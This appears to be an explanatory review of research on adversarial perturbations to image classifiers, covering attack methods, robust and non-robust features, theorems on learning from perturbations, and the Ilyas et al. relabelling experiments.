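# Whether adversarial perturbations carry recoverable class-relevant signal

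## The two questions and the background they need

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a classifier err. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks that label photographs, and the change is usually too slight for a person comparing the two versions to notice. In their review of the field, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) state that such a change exists for virtually any image that a network classifies correctly.

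The best-known case comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence, and raised or lowered its pixel values by the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although a person still sees a panda.

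The perturbed image is x + delta, where x is the original photograph and delta is the perturbation. The true class (panda) is the class of x. People often confuse two questions. The first is whether delta alone carries information about a class and, if so, whether that is the wrong class or the true one. The second is whether x + delta still determines the true class.

Goodfellow and colleagues also gave GoogLeNet the pattern of signs behind the perturbation on its own, and the network classified it as "nematode" with 8.2% confidence. This is weak evidence for a "no" to the first question, because it is one network's label for one pattern, and the pattern resembles nothing in the network's training data.

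The answer can also be "yes" for a trivial reason. The attacker computes delta from a network and a class, so delta may encode the class in a way that anyone who knows the code can read, even if delta looks nothing like the class. A much stronger claim is that the pattern in delta also occurs in ordinary images of that class and predicts the class there.

The two questions have independent answers. Suppose the attacker adds the same pattern to every image, like the "universal" perturbations that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe, which fool a network on most images. Delta then carries no information about an image's class, but subtracting it from x + delta recovers x, apart from values cut off at black or white. If delta is instead uniform grey minus x, the perturbed image is a blank grey square with no class information, and delta is a shifted photographic negative that contains all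 the information in x. If delta is strong random noise drawn without regard to the image, the class cannot be recovered from either delta or x + delta. Both answers can also be "yes". In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trained new networks on perturbed images with wrong labels and got useful classifiers of ordinary photographs, although people still recognised the original classes in the training images.

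Delta can also reveal the true class. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained a network on perturbed images and found that it then classified perturbed images more accurately than clean ones, an effect they called label leaking. Their attack used the true label to compute a simple, predictable change, which the network could apparently learn to recognise. The effect disappeared when they computed the perturbation without the true label, or in many steps instead of one.

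### Budgets and attacks

The perturbation budget, epsilon, is the largest allowed size of delta. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines the attacker's allowed set as every valid image z with d(x, z) ≤ epsilon, where d is a distance measure. The two most common measures are L-infinity, the largest change to any single pixel value, and L2, the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

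For small images with pixel values from 0 to 1, typical budgets are 8/255 (about 0.031) in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. One such dataset is CIFAR-10, which contains 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, each with 3,072 values. Changing every value by the full 8/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. A perturbation of length 0.5 can change one value by 0.5, far above the L-infinity limit, or all 3,072 values by about 2.3/255 each.

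Neither measure describes what a person sees. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) chooses the set of allowed perturbations "so that it captures perceptual similarity between images", but adds that better notions of similarity remain to be found. The budget is a proxy for whether an image still looks the same, and it becomes less reliable as it grows.

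An attack is an algorithm that searches the allowed set. Most attacks use the loss L(theta, x, y), a number that is high when a network with weights theta gives class y a low probability on image x. The gradient of the loss lists, for each pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues consults the gradient once:

delta = epsilon · sign(∇ₓ L(theta, x, y))

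Each pixel value moves by the full L-infinity budget, up where the loss gradient is positive and down where it is negative. If the loss were linear in the image, no other perturbation within that budget could raise the loss more.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts at x or at a random point in the allowed set and takes many small steps. At each step it computes the gradient again, moves the image in the direction that raises the loss, and returns it to the nearest allowed point if it has left the set. Repeating the step can make an attack much stronger. Kurakin and colleagues trained a network to withstand a one-step attack. With changes of up to 8 levels out of 255, the network kept 74.5% accuracy against that attack but only 3.0% against an iterated version of it.

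FGSM and PGD, as just described, are untargeted. They push the image away from its true class, and any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack picks a particular wrong class t, the target class, and lowers L(theta, x + delta, t) instead. Targeted attacks are more useful for the first question because they fix in advance a class whose signal delta might carry.

Researchers summarise the outcome as robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. A weak attack can overstate this figure because it misses perturbations that exist. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to make the search less dependent on the tester's skill. It runs four attacks with fixed settings: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a third gradient-based attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which uses only the network's outputs and no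 gradients. On more than 50 published models, AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one or two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. AutoAttack is still commonly used. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), a paper mainly about another subject, uses the same four attacks for its robustness tests.

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimal test, which may not be enough for defences with extra components. Such defences call for an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works. If the defence cleans the image before classifying it, the attack has to go through the cleaning step as well. If that step has no usable gradient, the attacker can run it normally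 but compute the gradient as if it had left the image unchanged. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defences, most of which had already passed adaptive tests by their inventors. They conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. A reported robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, and a claim to have recovered the true class strictly holds only for the perturbations tested.

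### Ways of resisting a perturbation

Adversarial training changes the network itself. Mądry and colleagues state its objective as

minimise over theta: E[ max over delta in S of L(theta, x + delta, y) ]

where S is the set of perturbations within the budget and E is the average over images x with labels y. The inner maximisation is an attack, in practice PGD, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on whatever the attack finds. Note that y does not change when delta is added. The objective takes for granted that the true class is still the right answer for x + delta, which is the second question answered "yes" by assumption.

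Other defences leave the classifier unchanged and process the image first. A denoiser is a function, usually a trained network, that takes a noisy image and returns an estimate of the clean one. Training adds random noise to clean images and penalises any difference between the denoiser's output and the original.

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, using a denoiser that works at many noise levels. To remove perturbations from a photograph, researchers add some noise to it and run the same procedure from there, which produces a clean image resembling the photograph.

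### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define terms for describing what a perturbation changes. They consider two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the dataset. Delta(x) is the set of perturbations allowed for x.

A feature is rho-useful, for some rho > 0, if it correlates with the label:

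E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ rho

It is gamma-robustly useful, for some gamma > 0, if some of that correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation of every image:

E[ inf over delta in Delta(x) of y · f(x + delta) ] ≥ gamma

A useful non-robust feature is rho-useful for some rho clearly above zero, but is not gamma-robustly useful for any gamma ≥ 0. An attacker can reverse its correlation with the label.

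An invented example shows how much two features of one image can differ. Suppose each image has 3,072 values and the first feature is a linear score, computed by multiplying each value by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, adding the results and subtracting a constant. The attacker lowers the score most by moving each value 8/255 against the sign of its weight. These shifts add up, lowering the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel and typically move the score by about 0.017. In Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial perturbations, the effect on a linear score grows in this way with the number of pixel values, while the largest change to any one value stays fixed.

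The second feature is mean brightness. A perturbation within the budget can change it by at most 8/255, or about 0.031, and the attack on the score does not change it at all if there are as many positive weights as negative ones.

A fairer comparison of 0.96 and 0.031 measures each shift relative to how much the feature varies across images. Suppose the score already has mean zero and variance one, and averages +0.90 for one class and −0.90 for the other. Its usefulness is 0.90, and the worst perturbation reduces this to 0.90 − 0.96 = −0.06. Suppose also that mean brightness averages 0.60 for the first class and 0.40 for the second, with an overall standard deviation of 0.125. Its usefulness is 0.10/0.125 = 0.80, and the worst perturbation removes 0.25, leaving 0.55. If an image of the first class has a score of 0.90 and a brightness of 0.60, the attack changes the sign of its score, to −0.06,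 but leaves its brightness at 0.569 or higher.

Standard training optimizes only for usefulness without an attacker, which favors relying on the score because the score is the better predictor. Robustness also depends on the perturbation budget. At 4/255, the score would keep a usefulness of 0.42 and count as robust.

The example also bears on the first question. An average score of 0.90 requires only a faint pattern in the images, about 7.5/255 per value, aligned with the signs of the weights. If the classes differ by such a pattern, the attack replaces it with the opposite pattern, which belongs to the other class. Delta then contains a pattern that is also present in ordinary images of the target class.

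The definitions do not guarantee this, however. Suppose a feature is the sum of mean brightness and a very sensitive linear score unrelated to either class. The sum still correlates with the label and an attacker can still reverse it, so it qualifies as a useful non-robust feature, but the perturbation that reverses it may contain only the unrelated part. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their framework allows such mixtures, but reply that networks trained on perturbations of that kind would fail on ordinary images, whereas theirs succeeded. Showing that a feature is "non-robust" therefore does not settle what delta carries, which has to be tested by experiment.

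### Information that is present and information that a decoder recovers

In the worked example a classifier that used only the score would get the perturbed image wrong, and its owner might conclude that the attack had destroyed the class. A glance at the brightness would correct that. Whether the information is present and whether a particular decoder recovers it are separate matters, and Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the distinction a formula. Let V be the set of predictors that an observer is able to use. The usable information that X gives about Y is

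I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

where each H_V is the lowest average prediction loss (the negative log of the probability given to the right answer) that any predictor in V achieves, without X in the first term and with X in the second. If V contains every possible predictor, this is Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure. With a smaller V it can be close to zero although the mutual information is high. Their example is an encrypted message, which contains all that the plain text contains and is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it.

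Decryption raises usable information, and Xu and colleagues even write that computation can create it. *Data Checklist* (2024) states more carefully that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. By the data processing inequality, if z is computed from x alone, then I(z, y) ≤ I(x, y), so z cannot contain more information about the class y than x did.

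One reason to denoise an image before classifying it is that a classifier in practice has to learn from a finite number of labelled examples. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2025) proves that an ideal classifier gains nothing from processing, then studies one that learns from such examples. The data form two overlapping Gaussian clouds, one per class, and the classifier estimates the centre of each cloud and picks the class with the nearer centre. Projecting the data onto fewer dimensions, while keeping the distance between the two centres the same, lowers the paper's approximation of the classifier's error for every finite number of examples, at least when both classes supply equally many. The projection can be learned from unlabelled data, so processing helps by adding general knowledge about the data that the classifier lacked.

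Turgeman and Tirer set aside the case of a fixed classifier given images unlike its training data, because processing unsurprisingly helps there. A standard network given perturbed images is in much the same position, so a denoiser can help it without adding any information about the image's class.

Successful recovery is stronger evidence than failed recovery. If a denoiser and classifier together identify the true class of x + delta well above chance over a large test set, the perturbed images must have contained information about that class. A single convincing picture proves much less, because a model that has learned what pandas look like can generate one from very little information. A failure proves even less, since a better decoder might have succeeded. Even above-chance accuracy needs to be checked for label leaking. If the attack encoded the true class in delta, the decoder may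 have found it there, and its accuracy would then be little evidence of what survived of x.

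## Theory: what a perturbation inherits from the training data

An attacker computes the perturbation, delta, from a network's weights. Those weights were learned from labelled images, so delta may contain some trace of the images. For networks with one hidden layer, researchers can work out algebraically what that trace is, and under some conditions delta is a rescaled sum of the training images.

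### A perturbation as a sum of training images

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, study a network with one hidden layer that sorts inputs into two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each hidden neuron leaves positive values unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a constant gamma between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only the hidden layer, in infinitesimally small steps, and continues indefinitely.

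Their starting point is a theorem that Frei and colleagues proved in 2023. Suppose the N training images x₁, …, x_N are nearly orthogonal. This means that the inner product ⟨xₙ, xₖ⟩, which multiplies matching values and adds the results, is close to zero for every pair of images. The trained network then classifies an image z by the sign of

b(z) = Σₙ λₙ yₙ ⟨xₙ, z⟩

where yₙ is the label of xₙ and the λₙ are positive weights within known bounds. The network is not linear, but its decision boundary is. Each training image counts for or against the class +1 according to its label and its similarity to z. The decision depends only on the vector q = Σₙ λₙ yₙ xₙ, a composite picture in which images of one class are added and images of the other subtracted.

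The best attack follows directly. To push an image towards label t as far as a Euclidean budget of epsilon allows, the attacker moves it along q:

delta = epsilon · t · q / |q|

Every image gets the same delta, apart from the sign. The sign indicates the target label, which is a trivial way to carry class information. The pattern also carries class information, in a less trivial way, because q is a sum of ordinary images of the two classes. These images are nearly orthogonal, so they do not cancel in the sum, and the inner product of q with any training image still has the sign of that image's label. Kumano and colleagues derive similar results for attacks that change only a few pixels and for attacks bounded in the L-infinity norm.

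### Training on relabelled images

In perturbation learning, a new network trains on perturbed images labelled with their target classes. In the theorem, a coin toss gives each image a new label tₙ, so about half the images keep their true label. The attacker perturbs each image towards its new label, and a new network trains from scratch on the results. If the perturbed images are still nearly orthogonal, Frei and colleagues' theorem applies again, with new weights λ′ₙ, and the new boundary is

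b′(z) = Σₙ λ′ₙ tₙ ⟨xₙ, z⟩ / Σₙ λ′ₙ + epsilon · b(z) / |q|

The image term, before the plus sign, comes from the relabelled images. The perturbation term, after it, is the original boundary multiplied by a positive constant. The random labels cancel in the perturbation term because each tₙ appears there twice, once as the label and once as the direction of the attack, and tₙ² = 1.

Whether the new network agrees with the original therefore depends on which term is larger. For a test image z that slightly resembles every training image, the coin tosses give the N contributions to the image term random signs, so most of them cancel. The contributions to the perturbation term keep their original signs. Kumano and colleagues find that the image term is at most of order d/N, where d is the number of pixel values, and the perturbation term is of order d/√N, so the perturbation term's relative size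 grows like √N. The proof assumes that the contributions to b(z) do not largely cancel, so it covers images for which the original network's evidence was fairly consistent.

The argument fails for an image that strongly resembles a few training images and hardly resembles the rest, such as an exact copy of a training image. For a copy, a single random label dominates the image term and is not averaged out, so both terms are of order d/N. The new network may then reproduce the wrong label it was trained on. Kumano and colleagues expect this to matter little in practice, because test sets rarely contain near-copies of training images.

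Averaging also fails if the new labels follow a rule instead of being random. Both terms can then grow at the same rate, and the outcome depends on the perturbation budget.

### A four-sample example

A small example has four "images" with four values each. The images 2e₁ = (2, 0, 0, 0) and 2e₂ = (0, 2, 0, 0) belong to class +1, and 2e₃ and 2e₄ belong to class −1. With equal weights, the composite q points in the direction of the unit vector (1, 1, −1, −1)/2.

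Now relabel the four samples +, −, +, −, so that 2e₂ and 2e₃ have the wrong label. The attacker adds epsilon · (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 to the samples with new label + and subtracts it from the others. To find the new boundary, multiply each perturbed sample by its new label and add them up, again with equal weights:

- the images contribute 2(1, −1, 1, −1);
- the perturbations contribute 2 · epsilon · (1, 1, −1, −1), because each subtracted perturbation is multiplied by a label of −1 and becomes positive again.

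The test point z = (1, 1, −1, −1) belongs to class +1 according to the original boundary. Its inner product is 2(1 − 1 − 1 + 1) = 0 with the image part and 8 · epsilon with the perturbation part, so the new network classifies it correctly for any positive epsilon. The point z = 2e₂ also belongs to class +1, but it is a copy of a mislabelled sample. Its inner products are −4 with the image part and 4 · epsilon with the perturbation part, so the new network misclassifies it unless epsilon exceeds 1, which is half the length of the sample.

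If every label is flipped instead, the images contribute −2(1, 1, −1, −1), the opposite of the original boundary. The new classifier misclassifies every point when epsilon is below 1 and classifies every point correctly when it is above 1.

This example illustrates the formula without enforcing the theorem's conditions. The original samples are orthogonal, but the perturbed ones are not, because they share a component along q. For the relabelling +, −, +, −, the orthogonality condition holds only up to an epsilon of about 0.13, even with the most favourable gamma. The weights λ′ₙ would not be exactly equal either.

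The conditions are just as restrictive for real data. They imply that the training images are linearly independent, so there can be no more images than pixel values. Two classes of CIFAR-10 together have 10,000 training images with 3,072 values each, which exceeds this limit. The perturbed images must also be nearly orthogonal, which limits epsilon to the order of √(d/N). Kumano and colleagues put the usual budget at the order of √d, which is about 100 times larger for 10,000 images, ignoring constants.

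They also prove a version of the result in which the attacker adds the perturbations to random noise instead of photographs. With no original image to interfere with delta, the new network agrees with the original network on nearly every input if the number of noise images is large and d exceeds its square. They tested this on artificial data in which the original "images" were also noise, with random labels. A network trained on 10,000 perturbed noise images with 10,000 values each reproduced 99% of those labels, although it had never seen the images they belonged to. Training on noise without perturbations gave about 50%. Since the labels were random, delta can carry over what the first network was taught even when the labels are meaningless.

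At 10,000 values, the theorem applies only to fewer than 100 noise images. The 99% result lies far outside this condition, so the effect evidently extends beyond what the theorem proves. With exactly 100 noise images, accuracy was 65%.

### Wide networks and arbitrary data

*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) replaces the orthogonality condition with a requirement that the hidden layer be very wide. Its theorem allows any data distribution, training time and perturbation size, and a large family of loss functions. It also uses a more standard attack, one step along the gradient of the network's own loss. The theorem still covers only two classes and networks with one hidden layer.

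For the simplest loss, the number of hidden neurons must exceed d² times the square of the two networks' combined training time, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the input dimension. For a CIFAR-10 image, d² alone is about 9.4 million. The bound looks pessimistic, because about 100 neurons were enough in experiments on Gaussian data.

Width helps because each neuron's weights then move very little during training, a regime known as lazy training. A neuron that is active on some image at the start is almost always still active on it at the end. This makes the gradient at an image xₙ easy to write down. Up to scaling and the sign of the target label, delta is

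(T/N) · Σₖ yₖ Φ(xₙ, xₖ) xₖ + a remainder

where T is the training time. For ordinary ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative values, Φ(xₙ, xₖ) is the probability that a randomly initialised neuron is active on both images. Delta is again a composite of the training images, but it now differs from image to image, because training images similar to xₙ get more weight. The remainder comes from the network's random starting weights. Its length stays bounded, up to logarithmic factors, while the sum can grow in proportion to T√d.

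Kumano and colleagues then prove that a network trained on the perturbations agrees with the original on a test input z if three conditions hold. The original network's leading sum at z must be large enough to outweigh the effects of random initialisation, the new network's leading sum must also be large enough, and the two sums must have the same sign. The signs are more likely to match when z consistently correlates positively with one class and negatively with the other. The proof covers both training on the perturbations alone and training on the perturbed images, but the second case needs more samples because the images interfere.

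The theorem holds for any data distribution, but on some data few inputs may satisfy its conditions. In an invented example with two pixel values, class +1 consists of (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and class −1 of (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Suppose the first network has learned this symmetrical pattern and keeps no trace of its starting weights. To push (−1, −1) towards +1, the attacker moves it outwards, in the direction (−1, −1). To push (1, 1) towards −1, the attacker moves it inwards, which is also the direction (−1, −1). With random targets, this delta appears equally often with both labels, as do the deltas in the other three directions, so a network trained only on the deltas can learn nothing from them.

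Someone who also sees the image can still recover the label, since an outward push means +1 at two of the points and −1 at the other two. So the image and delta together can carry class information that delta alone does not. This case cannot arise under the orthogonal-data theorem, because there every image gets the same delta up to sign.

### Reading the label from delta alone

Delta can also reveal a label when the network has learned nothing at all. In *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022) consider a two-layer ReLU network with random weights, f(x) = aᵀσ(Wx), where W holds the hidden weights, a holds the output weights and σ sets negative values to zero. The attacker takes one step along the gradient of the loss, using the true label y. This gives

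delta = −c · y · ∇f(x)

for some positive number c that varies from image to image. The theorem states that, with high probability, a single vector v satisfies ⟨v, yₙ deltaₙ⟩ > 0 for every image in the dataset. In other words, the sign of ⟨v, delta⟩ gives the label. The vector v = −Wᵀa works.

The gradients at different inputs all point in roughly the same direction. Wᵀa is a sum over all the hidden neurons, and the gradient at x is the same sum restricted to the neurons that are active on x, which is about half of them. In a simplified calculation that treats the active half as random, the inner product of Wᵀa and the gradient has mean 1/2 and variance 5/(4m) + 1/d + 2/(md), for m neurons and d pixel values. With 1,000 neurons and 3,072 pixel values, 1/2 is more than twelve standard deviations above zero. Because the gradients point in such similar directions, y determines which way delta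 points.

The attack is untargeted, so it reveals the true label. This result is a theoretical counterpart of the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues observed. In a targeted attack, the formula uses the target label, so by the same argument the attack would reveal that label instead.

Zhang and colleagues extend the proof to networks whose weights have moved only slightly in training. They could not extend it to FGSM with an L-infinity budget, because taking signs destroys the Gaussian structure that the proof uses. In experiments, they trained a ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 with a very small learning rate and computed one-step perturbations at intervals. Linear classifiers separated the perturbations of the training images perfectly throughout, and also did well on perturbations of unseen test images. With a learning rate 100 times larger, the separation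 was no longer perfect, but a linear classifier still labelled the perturbations more accurately than it labelled the original images. Varying the number of attack steps from 5 to 100 made little difference.

This class information differs in kind from the composite of training images. The gradient of a lazily trained network has one part from the random starting weights and another from training. Zhang and colleagues' proof relies on the part from the starting weights and treats the learned part as a small disturbance. In Kumano and colleagues' wide-network theorem, the starting weights produce the remainder, which the learned part has to grow larger than. A delta from an untrained network reveals a label to anyone who knows v, but v is a random direction unrelated to pandas or gibbons, so a classifier that used v on ordinary photographs should do no better than chance.

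The same effect complicates the second question. Zhang and colleagues show that the perturbed images are also linearly separable if each image has far more pixel values than the dataset has images and the network is wide enough. The classifier in their proof is orthogonal to every original image in the dataset, so it gets every label right using only the perturbations.

### Two Gaussian classes

Ilyas and colleagues model each class as a Gaussian distribution, whereas the earlier models treat the training set as a list of images. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x has mean y·μ and covariance Σ. The covariance describes how much each feature varies within a class and how the features vary together. The most accurate classifier takes the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ, which gives more weight to features that vary less.

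This classifier in effect measures distance in units of the data's own variation (the Mahalanobis distance). The attacker's budget uses plain Euclidean distance. In a direction where the data vary little, a change that costs the attacker almost nothing is large for the classifier. Ilyas and colleagues show that vulnerability in this model comes from the mismatch between the two measures. They consider an attacker who pays a penalty C for the size of the perturbation, instead of having a fixed budget. The attack then raises the loss by

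tr[(I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)²] − d

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and I is the identity matrix. For a given total variance, this is smallest when the data vary equally in every direction.

In an invented example with two independent features, the first has mean ±1 and variance 1, and the second has mean ±0.2 and variance 0.01. The second is the better predictor, because its class means lie two standard deviations from zero instead of one. With C = 200, the formula gives an increase of about 3.0. If the same total variance were shared equally between the features, the increase would be about 0.04.

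The accurate classifier gives the features weights of 1 and 20 and is right 98.7% of the time. Starting from the mean of class +1, at (1, 0.2), a perturbation of length 0.25 reaches its decision boundary. Nearly all of the change is in the second feature, which moves from 0.2 to about −0.05, while the first moves only from 1 to about 0.99. Delta has therefore moved a real feature of the data towards the wrong class. The first feature still indicates the true class, and a classifier that used only that feature would be right about 84% of the time with or without such a perturbation.

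Ilyas and colleagues also work out what adversarial training learns here. It finds the correct mean, but instead of the true covariance it learns, for small enough budgets,

Σ_r = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √((1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ²)

where 1/λ is zero without an attacker and grows with the budget. This mixes the data's covariance with the identity matrix, so the classifier behaves as if every feature were noisier than it is. The effect is greatest for the features with the least variation. In the example, 1/λ = 0.1 raises the first variance from 1 to 1.19 and the second from 0.01 to 0.137. The second feature's weight falls from 20 times the first to about 1.7 times. Reaching the boundary from the class mean now takes a perturbation of length 0.67, and accuracy on unperturbed data falls from 98.7% to about 90.8%.

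The best perturbation, delta, also changes. Its angle to the line between the two class means is about 76 degrees against the accurate classifier and about 49 degrees against the robust one. Ilyas and colleagues prove a general version of this result for the least favourable choice of mean. They suggest it explains why perturbations computed on robust networks look more meaningful to people, since those perturbations point more directly from one class to the other.

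### Depth, natural images and large budgets

These models leave out most of what distinguishes a modern image classifier, most seriously depth. In both theorems on perturbation learning, delta consists of training images added pixel by pixel. Kumano and colleagues acknowledge that deep networks are thought to extract higher-level features, which attacks exploit, and that their framework covers only low-level features. A deep network could instead put fragments of texture into delta that no single training image contains in that form. Deep networks can also mix unrelated features in the same neurons (superposition), and a perturbation might exploit that mixing instead of a feature of the target class.

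The orthogonal-data theorem fits natural images poorly because photographs are far from orthogonal to one another. The wide-network theorem allows such images, but its proof does not establish whether most photographs meet its three conditions. Gaussian classes are a much cruder description of photographs.

*Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (Hayes, 2020) gives an example of a result that does not carry over. Hayes adversarially trained a linear classifier on two one-dimensional Gaussian classes with means +1 and −1 and standard deviation 1. With a budget of 20, the attacker can move every example far past the other class's mean, so the training data are in effect mislabelled. The classifier still reached 84.06% accuracy on unperturbed data, compared with a best possible accuracy of 84.13%.

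The cause is a quirk of the training procedure. The classifier has one weight and is accurate whenever that weight is positive. With a linear loss, each training step on average raises a negative weight by an amount proportional to 20 + 1 and lowers a positive one by an amount proportional to 20 − 1, so the weight is positive slightly more often than negative. Hayes did not find this tolerance of huge budgets in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and advises caution in drawing general conclusions from linear classifiers on Gaussian data.

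The other results also hold only for limited values of the perturbation budget, epsilon. The orthogonal-data theorem requires epsilon to be very small, and Ilyas and colleagues' formula for the learned covariance holds only when epsilon is below some threshold.

### How far apart the classes lie

The theorems on perturbation learning do not address whether x + delta still determines the true class. They treat what remains of x as interference. The two-Gaussian model is more relevant, but it assumes part of the answer, because Gaussian classes always overlap, so some inputs are ambiguous even before an attack. Ilyas and colleagues note that in very similar settings a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

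Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart the classes are in four real datasets. For every training and test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, using L-infinity distance. The table gives the smallest distance in each dataset. MNIST contains handwritten digits, SVHN contains photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet is a selection of classes from a large collection of photographs.

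| Dataset | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The smallest distances are about 3 to 45 times the usual perturbation budget, with a few exceptions. In SVHN, Yang and colleagues had to set aside three of 73,257 examples: two copies of one image with conflicting labels, and one very noisy image. The exceptions in Restricted ImageNet were three duplicate pairs and two noisy images.

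A short theorem shows why the distances matter. Suppose that any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, and that the attacker moves an image by at most r. The perturbed image is then within r of its own class and at least r from every other class, so a classifier that picks the nearest class always gives the true class. For the CIFAR-10 training images, r is 0.106, or about 27/255, which is more than three times the usual 8/255. The answer to the second question is therefore "yes" for those images, since x + delta still determines the true class when the perturbation is within that distance.

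The guarantee is weaker for new images because the classifier in the theorem measures the distance to every possible image of a class, and nobody has all of those images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, not full distributions. Their test-set figures show that test images are far from training images of other classes, but not that they are any closer to training images of their own class.

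Separation between classes is also easy to achieve in a space with thousands of dimensions. Fifty thousand images of random noise, labelled by coin toss, would almost certainly be further apart than the photographs in CIFAR-10, yet a new noise image would have no true class to recover. The separation of real datasets rules out one explanation of adversarial perturbations, that attacks within the usual budgets turn images of one class into images of another. To classify a new perturbed image, a network needs to have learned features that survive the perturbation, and the distances do not show whether it can learn them from the available examples.

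## Networks trained on mislabelled perturbed images

The theorems on perturbation learning cover two classes and networks with one hidden layer. The experiment they set out to explain used deep networks, photographs and up to ten classes. Ilyas and colleagues carried it out as follows:

1. Train a standard network (a ResNet-50, a common deep image classifier) on ordinary labelled images.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that replaces each class with the next one on the list.
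3. Perturb the image towards its target class with 100 steps of PGD. The L2 budget was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for the larger photographs of Restricted ImageNet.
4. Replace the image's label with the target class.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the perturbed, relabelled images alone, and test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks like a collection of photographs with wrong labels, apart from the one in ten or so that keep their true label by chance when the targets are random. The new networks nevertheless classified ordinary test images far better than chance:

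| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The networks also scored well above chance on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, where the random-target network reached 55% and the fixed-rule network 44%.

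The Restricted ImageNet figures look better than the CIFAR-10 figures but are harder to interpret. Restricted ImageNet sorts 203 ImageNet classes into nine groups, and 118 of those classes are in the "dog" group. If every original class has the same number of test images, a classifier that always answers "dog" scores about 58%. Neither relabelling method makes "dog" the most common training label, so the networks did not simply learn to always answer "dog". But a network could still get much of its score from dog images alone, so the CIFAR-10 figures are more reliable.

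### Why the fixed rule is the stricter test

When target labels are assigned at random, the visible content of a training image does not predict its label. Learning what cats look like does not help a network predict the labels, so whatever it learns has to come from the perturbations.

The fixed rule gives each image the label of the next class in CIFAR-10's order, so every photograph of a cat gets the label "deer", and every photograph of a deer gets the label "dog". A network that learned only the visible shapes would call every ordinary cat a deer and score 0% on the test set. To score well, a network has to rely on the faint deer pattern that the attack added to the cats, even though the visible shapes predict the training labels perfectly.

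Ilyas and colleagues compared the influence of the perturbations and the visible content by testing the fixed-rule network twice, once with correct test labels and once with labels shifted by the same rule. Its answers matched the correct labels on 43.7% of test images, the shifted labels on 16.2%, and neither on the remaining 40.1%. The perturbations therefore had more influence than the visible content, but the visible content still had a considerable effect.

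A control repeated the experiment with perturbations computed on a robust network. Small perturbations usually don't change such a network's prediction, so they should contain little that predicts the target class. The fixed-rule network matched the correct labels on only 5.8% of test images and the shifted labels on 65.5%, so it had learned from the photographs rather than the perturbations. This rules out the possibility that any small targeted change, computed on any network, would have passed on the target class.

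### Copying a network or learning a pattern

In the published debate on the experiment, Eric Wallace objected that the new network may merely have copied the old one, a process known as distillation. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). They argue that the new network cannot have copied the old one's weights, because the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures. It may well have copied the old network's features, but that is what they had claimed. If the old network had relied on accidental patterns in its training set, a copy would rely on the same patterns and fail on new photographs.

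The reply is sound, and it also shows how important the choice of test images is. Kumano and colleagues' experiment with noise images showed that perturbations can pass on even random labels from one network to another, so successful copying alone is not evidence that the perturbations contain real class patterns. The evidence for such patterns is that the copy correctly classifies ordinary photographs that neither network saw in training.

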